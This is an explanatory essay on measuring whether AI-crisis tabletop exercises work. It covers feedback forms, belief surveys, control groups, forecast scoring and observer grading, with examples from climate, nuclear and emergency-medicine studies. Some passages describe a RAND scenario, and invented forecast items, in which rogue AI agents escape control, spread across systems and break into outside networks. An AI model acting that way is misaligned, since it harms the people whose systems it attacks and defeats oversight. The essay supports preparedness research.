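Universities have the best evidence on average ratings, because they run the same course many times with different teachers. In the ideal study, students are randomly assigned to sections of one course with the same syllabus and final exam, and they rate their teacher before taking the exam. If ratings track teaching quality, sections with higher average ratings should get higher average marks. A 1981 meta-analysis found a correlation of .43 between the two, and universities cited it for decades to justify using student ratings in hiring and promotion.

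Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, reanalyzed the data and found that the result came from small studies. With only a handful of sections, chance can produce almost any correlation. Two 1953 studies of introductory psychology courses, each with five sections, found correlations of about .9 and −.8. Small studies with high correlations were more likely to be published because journals prefer striking results. Large studies found little or no correlation. Across 97 studies, after adjusting for this bias, Uttl and colleagues concluded that ratings account for at most about 1% of the variance in learning. Among the studies that controlled for students' prior knowledge or ability, the relationship was indistinguishable from zero.

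The nearest equivalent in AI exercises would be several facilitators running one scenario from the same script. The university evidence suggests that an organisation that keeps only its highest-rated facilitators will end up with popular facilitators but no better-prepared participants. The evidence is less informative about comparing different scenarios, because all the sections in these studies taught the same material. A scenario about a problem that participants never face could deserve its low rating. Ranking scenarios therefore requires measuring how well each one achieves its purpose.

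Organisers cannot use their own feedback forms to find out what ratings predict, either. In a session of 13 people, a true correlation of .18 could easily show up as anything between −.4 and .7. Most of the scores will also be 4s and 5s, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything.

### Training can work even when ratings don't predict who benefits

Even so, *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) found that training works quite well on average. It pooled 397 effects from 162 sources, excluding the weakest designs, which only tested a single group before and after. Measured in standard deviations, a unit of how much people typically differ from one another, the average effect was 0.60 for reactions, 0.63 for learning, 0.62 for behaviour on the job and 0.62 for results such as productivity. An effect of 0.62 means that the average trained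 employee does better than about 73% of untrained ones, if scores follow the usual bell curve.

An effect of 0.62 is compatible with a correlation of .07. The effect measures how much training improves the group on average, while the correlation measures whether people who enjoyed the training improved more than those who didn't. A course that improves everyone by the same amount can have a large effect even though ratings don't predict who does better afterwards.

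In the 17 studies that measured both learning and behaviour on the job, Arthur and colleagues found that the effect of training fell from 0.66 for learning to 0.44 for behaviour. The nearly identical averages don't show this drop because different studies measured different outcomes. An effect of 0.44 is still worth paying for, since it puts the average trainee ahead of about 67% of untrained people, compared with about 75% on the learning measure.

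These figures may overstate the effect of a tabletop exercise. Of the 397 effects, 393 came from journal articles, and companies have little reason to write articles about courses that achieved nothing. Results also varied with the teaching method. For thinking skills, courses that consisted only of discussion had an average effect on learning of 0.20, compared with 0.45 for lectures alone and 0.50 for lectures combined with discussion. The 0.20 is an average of only eight effects, which varied a great deal. For interpersonal skills, discussion alone had a much larger effect, at 0.61. Tabletop exercises use both kinds of skill, so the comparison does not show that the format is ineffective, but it gives organisers a reason to teach some facts before the discussion.

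### What happens back at work

The drop between learning and behaviour has a good deal to do with the workplace. Grossman and Salas reviewed the research on transfer and kept only the factors with strong and consistent support. Some belong to the trainee, and cognitive ability was the strongest single predictor in the meta-analysis by Blume and colleagues. Others belong to the course, such as practising in conditions that resemble the job. The rest depend on what the trainee finds when she returns:

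- **Climate.** Cues and consequences at work either prompt people to use what they learned or discourage them.
- **Support.** Supervisors and colleagues both have to back the new way of doing things.
- **Opportunity.** People need the resources and occasions to use a skill, or it fades.
- **Follow-up.** Feedback, reference sheets and reviews after the course keep the learning alive.

An official who attends an AI exercise may decide that her department should have a list of systems to disconnect first in an attack. If her director thinks AI crises are science fiction, she will meet a poor climate and no support. Even if he is enthusiastic, she can't practise running a national response to rogue AI agents until an incident occurs, which may take years. A supervisor who has taken a course on handling complaints can try out what they learned when they return to work. Most of the studies behind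 the correlations concern people like the supervisor, so their results probably make courses that prepare people for rare events look more effective than they are.

The official can do smaller things soon, though, such as asking who has the authority to disconnect a system or adding a phone number to a plan. A rating of usefulness might predict these acts, since she can already see whether her job allows them. Their effect is also visible within months, which makes it possible to see what an exercise changed.

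The meaning of a rating also depends on who fills in the form. When junior analysts play cabinet members, as they did in some of RAND's Robot Insurgency runs, they answer a question about usefulness in "your job" as analysts. High scores would suggest that the exercise is useful to analysts, but would not be evidence that it would help a cabinet.

### What to put on the form

A two-minute feedback form is still useful because it is the quickest way to find out that people couldn't hear the video briefing, that the rules were confusing or that one person did all the talking. Alliger and colleagues point out that strong dislike of training can damage a training department whether or not people learned anything, so an organiser would want to know about it before she next asks for funding. Ratings also roughly measure motivation, which is a reasonable goal for an awareness-raising session. But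 the organiser should not present a high average as evidence that the exercise improved anyone's decisions.

General attitudes predict specific acts poorly, so questions about usefulness should name an act. Alliger and colleagues advise scoring usefulness separately from enjoyment, and a knowledge question with a right answer can replace "How much did you learn?" A form for a government exercise might look like this:

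| Question | What the organiser does with the answer |
|---|---|
| Which task or decision in your job over the next three months will you handle differently because of today? Write "none" if there isn't one. | Counts the "none" answers and keeps the others to check later |
| What could stop you, and whose agreement would you need? | Learns about obstacles at work, and perhaps whom to invite next time |
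| Who in your organisation can order a system shutdown at night? | Marks it against the real answer |
| Was there a point when the scenario, the rules or your role confused you? | Repairs the session |
| How much did you enjoy the session? | Watches for very low scores and otherwise ignores it |
| May we contact you and a colleague in three months? | Makes the follow-up possible |

The first question is the most informative. An average usefulness rating of 4.6 is hard to interpret, but if nine of 13 participants write "none", the organiser knows that the exercise is unlikely to change what those nine do. Participants who name a task have made a prediction about their own behaviour that somebody can check. The shutdown question works best if participants also answer it on arrival, since some will already know the answer.

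The timing of the usefulness question may matter as much as its wording. At the end of a session people can only guess whether it will prove useful, so Alliger and colleagues suggest asking again after one, three or six months, when they will know. They also suggest asking supervisors, who can see whether anything changed and whose answers aren't influenced by having enjoyed the session. Organisers can use existing questionnaires for the follow-up. QIC-WD's *Training Transfer* recommends a six-item measure from 1996 of whether people are using what they learned, and another from 1999 of how far their workplace encourages it. The organisers of the Warsaw animal welfare game could send both to its 19 players in one email.

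## Measuring changes in beliefs

An organiser can measure how players' beliefs change by asking them the same questions before and after an exercise. This pre-post survey takes little more work than a feedback form, and players don't have to estimate how much their own views changed. Before a Robot Insurgency session, for instance, the organiser might ask how likely it is that AI agents acting on their own would be behind an unexplained cyberattack, then ask again when the session ends two hours later. It is harder to tell what caused any difference between the two answers, and whether it is an improvement.

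### A talk at Harvard

The closest published example on AI is a study of a talk rather than an exercise. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly with objections gathered from colleagues, before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Soares and Kestin report how the audience's opinions changed. They asked people to choose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded.

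Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
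| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

It makes sense that newcomers moved most, since more of the hour was new to them. The bottom row reflects two people out of ten. Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so participants struck by how much was new may have rated themselves less familiar than they would have beforehand.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and it started out far more worried than AI researchers, who gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to a similar question in a 2023 survey. That question did not assume that companies carry on unimpeded, and the survey took place before much of the recent progress in AI. An audience of sceptical officials might change its views more than this one did, or not at all.

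After listening to the speaker for an hour, people may also have wanted to please him by giving the higher number he plainly hoped for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure, which anonymous polling reduces but can't remove. Soares, the speaker, also co-authored the study, which had no control group.

Grouping answers into seven ranges adds a smaller distortion. Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so a move from 59% to 61% counts as 20 points, while a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change.

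### Who answers the second time, and what they mean

Suppose 20 players fill in the first survey. Ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and ten at 60%, so the average is 40%. Nobody changes their mind, but five of the players who said 20% leave without filling in the second survey. The average of the remaining 15 is 47%, so the exercise seems to have raised the average by seven points.

Comparing each participant's answers before and after the exercise removes this error, but organisers often run the surveys in a way that makes this impossible. *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* describes an American hospital exercise in which the first survey went to all 29 trainee doctors and the second went only to those who attended. Both surveys were voluntary, and the first was anonymous. Organisers can still match anonymous surveys if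 each participant puts the same made-up code on both forms.

Matching still can't show what the missing people would have said. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week wargame in which 108 student teams from 18 Australian universities built AI-driven social media accounts to sway a simulated election among 4,000 AI voters. The survey had 256 student respondents before the game and 83 after. Those who left had about the same technical skills as those who stayed, which is mildly reassuring. But the survey was largely about attitudes, and students who grew uneasy about writing propaganda may have been more likely to drop out.

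The organisers hoped that students who practised manipulation would become more confident at spotting it, but they did not. Before the game, students mostly agreed that they would feel guilt, shame and anxiety if they spread misinformation. Afterwards, they typically gave a neutral answer or disagreed. If this effect is real, the wargame did some harm, and Vassar and colleagues found it only because they asked about an outcome they did not want.

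The guilt question may also have changed meaning for students during the game. Beforehand, they had to imagine lying to real voters, but after four weeks of lying to software, some may have answered about the game. Researchers call this a response shift, and it can hide learning as well as imitate it. An official might rate her understanding of AI-enabled attacks at 4 out of 5 before an exercise, discover during it how much she had missed, and rate her understanding at 3 afterward. Her rating would fall even though she had learned more about the attacks.

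One remedy is to ask for the before and after ratings together at the end, so that people apply the same standard to each. *The Construction and Evaluation of a Pediatric Emergency Medicine Bootcamp* describes a course that did this by asking doctors to rate how prepared they felt at the end and how prepared they had been that morning. But the doctors had to remember the morning accurately, and anyone can see that the current rating is supposed to be higher. Response shift affects probabilities and factual questions less than ratings of one's own understanding, because 40% means roughly the same thing before and after the exercise.

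### The arithmetic of a control group

Even a perfect set of matched answers needs a control group. These invented numbers show how much difference a control group can make. Each is a group's average estimate of the chance of a major AI-enabled attack within five years.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played the exercise | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Read a briefing on the same scenario | 40 | 49 | +9 |
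| Did neither | 40 | 44 | +4 |

The players' beliefs moved 12 points, but those of people who only read the briefing moved 9. The role play and discussion therefore account for 3 points. The other 9 came from things both groups shared, such as the facts in the scenario, that week's news, and the effect of being asked about a danger.

If the organiser would otherwise have done nothing, the bottom row is the right comparison. Relative to that row, the effect of the exercise is 12 − 4 = 8 points and the effect of the briefing is 5 points. A funder choosing between a tabletop exercise and a document needs the difference between those effects, which is 3 points.

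Subtracting the control group's results from the players' results removes the effect of wanting to please the host only if both groups feel that wish equally. Players who have spent two hours with a friendly facilitator probably feel it more than people who read a PDF, so it helps if someone other than the facilitator sends out the survey. The subtraction also assumes that the groups were alike to begin with, which random assignment makes likely.

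### Climate negotiations

Researchers have studied a climate negotiation game, World Climate, far more thoroughly than any AI exercise. More than 42,000 people in 77 countries played it between August 2015 and May 2018. Players act as delegations to United Nations climate talks and bargain over emissions cuts, forests and payments to poorer countries. The facilitator enters their pledges into a simulator, which immediately shows how much the planet would warm by 2100. In the developers' experience, the first round of pledges always falls short, so the delegations negotiate again.

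*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed people before and after 39 sessions in eight nations. The sessions lasted 90 minutes to three hours. Of the 2,042 participants, 42% gave usable answers to both surveys. All the measures run from 0 to 1, and the first two are the share of people who answered correctly.

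| Measure | Before | After | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that humans are the main cause | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Understands how carbon dioxide builds up | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Knows the likely impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Sense of urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intends to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

These gains are modest, and without a control group it is unclear how much of them a lecture would have produced. Rooney-Varga and colleagues add that the first survey may have primed people to notice certain points, and suggest giving it to only a random half of participants.

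Self-selection, at least, doesn't seem to explain the results. About 44% of the participants played because a course unrelated to climate change required it, and they gained about as much as the volunteers. Americans who opposed regulation of free markets were more sceptical at the start, but they also changed their views. The share of them who named humans as the main cause of climate change rose from 65% to 82%, compared with a rise from 86% to 91% among supporters of regulation.

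The gains came almost entirely from people who started low. On urgency, the lowest third improved by 0.86 standard deviations, while the highest third fell slightly. Rooney-Varga and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since people who are already alarmed have little room to become more so. Part of the pattern is probably regression to the mean. Answers vary from day to day, so the lowest third includes people who happened to answer low and would have scored higher the next day without any game. The same variation pulls the top third down. Newcomers to AI risk may well learn the most from an exercise, but an organiser who reports gains only for the lowest scorers will find an improvement even if the exercise had no effect.

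### Randomised tests

Few researchers have randomly assigned people to play a wargame or do something else and then compared their beliefs. Waddington, Thomas and colleagues did this in *Education from inside the bunker*. They assigned 141 students either to play the computer game Defcon for about an hour or to read news articles about nuclear war for 45 minutes. In Defcon, the player fights a nuclear war from a bunker and is scored on how many millions of people they kill. The researchers told students only that the study was about representations of violence and learning, which made it harder to guess the desired answer.

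The survey had 12 statements and was scored from 12 to 60, with higher scores meaning a more negative view of nuclear war. Players rose from 35.8 to 38.7, which would look like success in a study without a control group. The control group, who read a folder of articles instead, rose from 35.9 to 39.6, so the game did about 0.9 points worse. Waddington and colleagues call the difference significant, with a probability of .03 that chance alone would produce it. But the F of 2.04 they report corresponds to a probability of about .16, so it is safer to conclude that the game and the articles worked about equally well.

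The control group's answers also revealed a flaw in the questionnaire. Players agreed much more in the second survey that supplying nuclear power plants to other countries was a bad idea, but agreement rose even more among the readers in the control group, by 1.5 points on a five-point scale. The researchers had reworded the statements between surveys, which may explain some of that increase.

Players and readers diverged on two statements. Readers came to think a nuclear war within ten years was more likely, while players came to think it slightly less likely. Players also grew a little more pessimistic about surviving one, and readers less so. With 12 statements tested, two such differences could be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a vivid game must make an event seem more likely.

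A larger pair of experiments measured how close a danger feels separately from what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI system about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. In the first experiment, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a specialist after cuts to medical training grants. In the second, it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. One comparison group read a story by experts on the same broad issue, and another used the same AI system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Differences between groups are reported in standard deviations.

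| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite cybersecurity (894 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Experts' story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Experts' story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Personal stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount. Support for the policy rose a good deal on satellites but barely on science funding, where the 0.10 increase could be chance. The effect on closeness also depends on the comparison, shrinking by more than half when the alternative is a decent story instead of unrelated writing.

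Newcomers again changed their views most. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations over the experts' story, but it made almost no difference among the rest. This supports the Harvard pattern, and the study's design is much stronger. Most officials know as little about AI agents escaping control as the public does about satellite security, so an AI exercise may well shift their policy views. But Ashkinaze and colleagues tested people writing alone, and officials arguing in a room could pull one another back towards their earlier views.

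### Months later

All of these results come from surveys given shortly after the event. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies, most of them about tabletop exercises. Only one of the 15 studies surveyed participants again months later.

*Extending the Reach of Pediatric Emergency Preparedness* (So et al., 2019) describes an exercise held by video link in February 2017, in which 26 paediatricians and public health staff from four American states talked through a disaster affecting children. Of the 18 people whose answers the researchers compared, 10 said before the exercise that they could identify their state's strengths and weaknesses in paediatric emergencies, and 16 said so afterwards. Fourteen people answered follow-up surveys at one month and at six. Four reported progress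 in raising awareness among possible partners at one month, and seven did at six months. The numbers were the same for progress in running similar exercises of their own.

The numbers are small and self-reported, but the direction is interesting because organisers usually run follow-up surveys to check for fading. Since knowledge fades while actions take time to arrange, an organiser who checks only at one month may measure knowledge near its peak and miss most of the actions.

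*A Statewide Collaboration to Deliver and Evaluate a Pediatric Critical Care Simulation* reports that gains in scores faded after a hands-on course for American ambulance crews. Six months after the course, 47% of those who replied still scored higher than they had before it. Only 23% of participants replied, and they were older and more experienced than the rest, so the figure for the whole group could be quite different.

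A long gap between surveys can make a change in answers hard to interpret. *Evaluation of a cross-border field simulation exercise on the response to outbreaks* reports that 61% of respondents in 2019 said a field exercise on the border between Kenya and Tanzania had improved their understanding of emergency roles. In 2022, 94% said so. People may have come to value the exercise after living through a pandemic, or those who already valued it may have been more likely to answer an email three years later. Both surveys were anonymous, so nobody can match individuals' answers to check.

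Climate researchers have followed up the most players, though mostly through self-reports. Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025), with a sample of over 1,200, reports that many players of its Climate Action Simulation took real-world actions months afterwards and credited the game. Climate Interactive develops the game, so it has an interest in a positive result, and people are poor judges of what they would have done without it.

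### Learning or persuasion

A change in beliefs can be large, lasting and well measured and still leave people with less accurate beliefs. Scenario writers decide who launched the attack, how fast the AI agents spread and whether Beijing keeps its word. Players who spend two hours in the scenario may leave believing its premises, which nobody has shown to be true.

Wargamers have long worried about this. Senior officials often rely on lessons from games they once played, according to PolicyEd, a policy education site, and organisations have changed a game's rules to get the result they wanted. A writer in Lawfare warns that the staff who decide the outcome of players' moves can steer a game towards whatever its sponsor needs to justify. Sponsors of AI exercises have views too. Some are groups that expect a catastrophe, and others are companies that would like to shape the laws passed after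 one.

In the World Climate sessions, people whose sense of urgency and hope grew also became more willing to act, while gains in knowledge had no significant link with willingness. The feelings seem to have motivated them. That is fine when the premises are sound, as they are for climate change, but a gripping game built on a mistaken premise could motivate people just as well.

The simplest check is to ask factual questions with known answers. Before playing World Climate, only a third of people understood that carbon dioxide keeps building up in the air as long as emissions exceed what oceans and plants remove. Afterwards, half did. The right answer follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the facilitator's opinion. A later study of business, government and charity leaders, *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and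 colleagues, 2026), found that players got better at identifying policies that achieve little, including popular ones such as planting trees. This is encouraging because it goes against what people like to believe. However, the answer key is less independent if it comes from the simulator the players had just used.

Evaluators of an AI exercise can ask players what a company must report after an incident, or what AI agents have done in documented cases. Some questions should cover points where the scenario departs from the record for dramatic effect. If AI agents in the scenario seize factories within a week, evaluators can ask whether anything similar has really happened. If players are more likely to answer wrongly after the exercise than before it, they have mistaken part of the plot for fact.

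### Forecasts and the Brier score

Most of the questions AI exercises deal with have no known answers yet, but organisers can ask participants to forecast whether specific events will happen within a year, then score the forecasts when the year ends. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

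Take a player who moves from 40% to 52% on some event. If it happens, her score improves from (1 − 0.40)² = 0.36 to (1 − 0.52)² = 0.23. If it doesn't, her score worsens from 0.16 to 0.27. On average she gains only if the true probability was above 46%, the midpoint between her two answers. One event can't reveal that, so she needs a list of questions. Here are three invented ones for the next 12 months:

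| Event | Before | After | Outcome | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents knock out a country's banks for a day | 10% | 40% | No | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| The government publishes a plan for shutting down rogue AI agents | 20% | 10% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| An AI company admits that its agent broke into an outside system | 50% | 80% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.10** | **0.07** |

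Her forecasts improved overall, although the exercise made her far too worried about the banks. An organiser who had asked only about the banks would have seen that she was alarmed, but not whether the alarm was justified. Three questions are still too few to rule out luck. The control group should make the same forecasts, since everyone becomes better informed as the year goes on.

The method is seriously limited because nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, and a person who predicts next year's incidents well may have poor judgement about an unprecedented crisis. But if a group's short-term forecasts get worse after an exercise, the organisers have a reason to distrust its long-term ones. The industry insiders who told Curi that they expected a major AI event within six to 12 months made a short-term forecast that can be scored, and anyone who wrote down their probabilities could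 do so by the end of 2027.

### Two games with opposite premises

An organiser can also run the exercise twice with a different premise each time, as defence researchers already do. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence site, describes experimental wargames on how drones affect escalation, in which nearly identical groups face the same shootdown of an aircraft and only one detail about the aircraft differs. Those games were meant to test how the detail changed players' decisions, but the design works equally well for beliefs.

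RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario would suit a test of whether learning who was behind a fictional attack changes participants' beliefs, because the attacker's identity stays hidden until the second round. Half the groups could learn, as in the current version, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The other half could learn that a criminal gang had used AI tools that followed its instructions. Before and after the exercise, all participants would estimate the chance that uncontrolled AI agents would be behind a real attack of this kind.

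Suppose both halves of the participants start with an estimate of 20%, and their scripts differ only in the ending. If the first half finishes at 35% and the second at 10%, the 25-point gap comes from the script and shows how strongly the exercise pulls people towards whatever ending the organiser writes. If both halves instead finish near 30%, the ending made little difference, and the shared briefing or the discussion moved them. That looks more like learning, though not certainly, since both versions may share an assumption the designers didn't notice, such as that AI tools are capable of the attack.

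Some answers should improve whichever ending a group sees. For example, players should list more plausible culprits when asked who might be behind an unexplained attack. An official who considers four suspects instead of one has gained something useful, even if her estimate of the likelihood of rogue AI hasn't changed.

At the end, organisers should tell each group about the other ending, since otherwise they knowingly leave half the officials with a lopsided impression. They can then ask for the estimates a third time to see how much of the 25-point gap remains once players know the ending was arbitrary.

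## Judging the decisions made during an exercise

An official can hold accurate beliefs about AI agents and still respond badly to an attack by them. She may wait too long, forget to warn the power companies or order a shutdown without the authority to do so. A survey won't reveal these mistakes, but a trained observer can record them as they happen. American emergency managers already have a system for this, and organisers of AI exercises could borrow much of it.

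### How emergency managers grade performance

Under the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP), planners write down before an exercise what participants should be able to do, and observers then grade them against those expectations. The program's 2020 doctrine is still in use. The Federal Emergency Management Agency wants to keep using the program's reporting forms (Federal Register, 2026). It expects 253 state, local and tribal governments to submit 471 documents a year, each taking about 31 hours.

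The doctrine includes a sample objective for a fictional Central City. Within 15 minutes of first hearing of a hazardous material spill, city staff must write and send a public alert, following the communications annex of the city's emergency plan. Planners link the objective to a capability the city needs, such as warning the public. For each capability they set a target with a task, a size and a time limit, such as reaching 20,000 residents in 15 minutes. They then break the target into critical tasks from the city's own plans, which here might be logging the call, drafting the message, getting approval and sending it.

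A lead evaluator recruits observers who know the field and trains them in the plans, the scenario and the forms. During the exercise, the observer notes what staff did and when. She then completes an evaluation guide, a form with space for her notes, a grade for each target and an overall grade for the capability. The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2013) defines four grades, which might apply to Central City like this:

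| Grade | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| P, performed without challenges | Staff achieved the objective safely, followed plans and laws, and did not hamper other work | A correct alert goes out after 11 minutes |
| S, performed with some challenges | The same, but the observer saw room for improvement | It goes out after 14 minutes because staff had to hunt for a password |
| M, performed with major challenges | Staff achieved the objective but hampered other work, added to safety risks or broke a plan, rule or law | It goes out after nine minutes without the approval that the annex requires |
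| U, unable to be performed | Staff did not achieve the objective | It goes out after 22 minutes |

The Transportation Research Board's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026) uses the same four grades. The grades are crude, since an alert sent seven minutes late gets the same U as one that is never sent. The observer's notes and times are therefore more useful than the grade.

In a tabletop exercise, nobody sends an alert. Evaluators can still grade whether staff knew who approves the message, but "we'd have it out in ten minutes" is a prediction and shouldn't be rated P ("performed without challenges").

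After the exercise, evaluators compare what happened with what should have happened under the current plans and look for the cause of any difference. Their conclusions go into the after-action report and the improvement plan.

### What studies of tabletop exercises measure

*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of exercises for the early medical response to mass-casualty incidents. It groups the measures by Kirkpatrick level and adds a category for structured scoring of performance during the exercise, such as how accurately participants sorted casualties by urgency. A study could count in several categories.

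| Purpose of the exercise | Studies | Reactions | Learning | Performance in play | Later behaviour | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearse a triage procedure | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Practise decisions as a team | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Test how organisations work together | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **All** | **13** | **10** | **10** | **8** | **2** | **3** |

The seven team exercises most resemble a typical AI safety tabletop, in which one group works through a scenario. All seven evaluations measured learning, but none checked whether participants behaved differently at work. Only one retested them, a week later.

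All the later measures come from three studies. In Manchester, participants reported using what they had learned in an exercise when they responded to the Arena bombing soon afterwards, and the region distributed casualties better. In Connecticut, researchers followed hospitals for two years after an exercise about a school bus crash and developed measures of the hospitals' readiness for injured children. In Sweden, some of the 16 doctors on a disaster medicine programme became preparedness coordinators for their departments or began training as simulation instructors. Their organisations also ran the course again and revised contingency plans.

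These results are encouraging, but none of the three studies was a controlled experiment. Doctors who sign up for disaster training are the most likely to become preparedness coordinators anyway.

Prashanth and colleagues argue that an evaluation should match the purpose of the exercise, so the organisers of a triage rehearsal need not prove that it changed a hospital. This is sensible, but organisers who say that participants will make better decisions are making a claim about later behaviour. A good score in the session is weak evidence for that claim, because skill shown on a course had a correlation of only .18 with transfer.

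Chambers and colleagues found that few public health exercises used structured performance indicators. Only six of the 15 studies they reviewed gave enough information to satisfy more than half of the items on a standard quality checklist.

They also describe a trade-off. Evaluators need the same measures every time to compare agencies, or one agency in different years, but they need detailed questions about a particular agency to find faults in its plan. Organisers of AI exercises face the same choice when they adjust a scenario between runs.

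Two of the review's practical points would make AI exercises easier to score. The first is to ask the group for specific decisions tied to a time, such as whether to close schools now. The second is to keep the facilitator mostly out of the discussion when the aim is to assess performance, because a question like "Have you considered the legal position?" earns the group credit for an issue it didn't raise itself.

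### Whether two observers would agree

A grade is useful only if another competent observer would give a similar one. Two people can grade the same session to test this, but counting how often their grades match can make the grading look more reliable than it is.

Suppose two observers grade 20 tasks and agree on 14 of them, or 70%. Each gives 14 Ps, four Ss and two Ms. If they had assigned those grades at random, they would still have matched on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of tasks on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for these chance matches. Here it is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So when most grades are Ps, 70% agreement is much weaker than it sounds.

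Some tasks are easier to grade consistently than others. Two of the studies that Prashanth and colleagues reviewed set out to measure agreement on triage. Their organisers trained the raters, gave them reference sheets and scoring guides, and scripted the scenario. Triage also has a reference answer for each patient, whereas whether "the group considered its legal position adequately" is a matter of opinion.

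Judges' opinions of the same answers can differ, as a forecasting experiment shows. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) had five economics students rate short answers by game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically. The students scored each answer from 0 to 10 on how much knowledge of game theory it showed and how far its writer had applied that knowledge. Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when a panel's ratings are perfectly consistent, was .69 for knowledge and .42 for application.

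Those figures describe the average of five raters, which smooths out differences between raters. A standard formula, α / (5 − 4α), estimates the reliability of a single rater at about .31 for knowledge and .13 for application. The students could reread the text they were rating, whereas an observer at a live exercise also has to catch what people say when they talk over one another.

When only one person takes notes on a session, nobody can tell how much the notes depend on who wrote them. RAND could test this by asking one of the analysts who watch its sessions to grade the group separately.

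The two observers should finish grading before they talk to each other. HSEEP's debrief brings evaluators together to form a shared understanding, which helps them write a report but makes it impossible to tell whether they agreed independently. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001), a chapter on using role-play to forecast decisions, recommends raters who work independently and don't know the purpose of the study. It also suggests video, which would let the second observer grade the session later. Even if the observers agree, their grades may be wrong, since two colleagues from the same think tank may have the same blind spots.

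### What counts as a good decision in an AI crisis

An observer in Central City can check staff's actions against the communications annex. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency runs believed that the United States had no comparable plan for rogue AI agents. The 2013 evaluation guide covers forensics and attribution (tracing an attack to its source), which is the problem those players face in the first turn. But planners are meant to copy the critical tasks from existing plans, so the organiser of an AI exercise would have few to copy.

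An organiser could grade groups by the scenario's ending instead, so that any group that blamed China is wrong. This would be unfair, because a group can reason well from the available evidence and still guess wrong. It is better to judge how the group reached its decision. HSEEP evaluators already watch how participants use plans, who has which role and authority, how decisions come about and how information reaches other agencies and the public. These headings suggest several things that an observer can record without knowing the right answer. Here are two invented groups deciding whether to disconnect a region's data centres:

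| What the observer records | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes until the first decision | 12 | 31 |
| Key facts requested, out of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Organisations notified, out of 8 on a list | 8 | 5 |
| Checked who has legal authority | No | Yes, correctly |
| Options discussed before choosing | 2 | 5 |

**Time to decide** needs to be judged against a deadline in the scenario. If the AI agents will reach the next region at minute 40, Group B's 31 minutes did no harm, but if they arrive at minute 20, its careful discussion ended too late. Without a deadline, scoring groups by time favors hasty decisions. Tabletop exercises also compress time, so a group's time shows only whether it can settle a question during the exercise and is a poor guide to how long a real committee would take.

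**Information sought** is easy to score if the facilitator reveals some facts only on request, for example that the data centres also host the region's hospital records. These facts should be ones that could change the decision, since otherwise a group can score well by asking about everything.

To judge **who was notified**, the organisers need to list, before the session, whom the group should contact and how. If the rogue agents have compromised the networks, as one of RAND's groups thought likely, emailing all eight organisations may reveal the group's plans to the agents.

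Judging **legal authority** requires an answer key written by a lawyer, because Group A may have ordered something that no official has the power to order. If a group asks who can make a private company disconnect its data centre and discovers that nobody knows, it has found a gap in the law or the plan. The observer should report the gap and not mark the group down for it.

**The range of options** is the number of different courses of action the group raises before it commits to one. Several proposals to shut everything down, for example, count as one option. Evaluators should count the options before the facilitator shows any menu of choices, and should record whether anyone proposed waiting or taking a reversible step.

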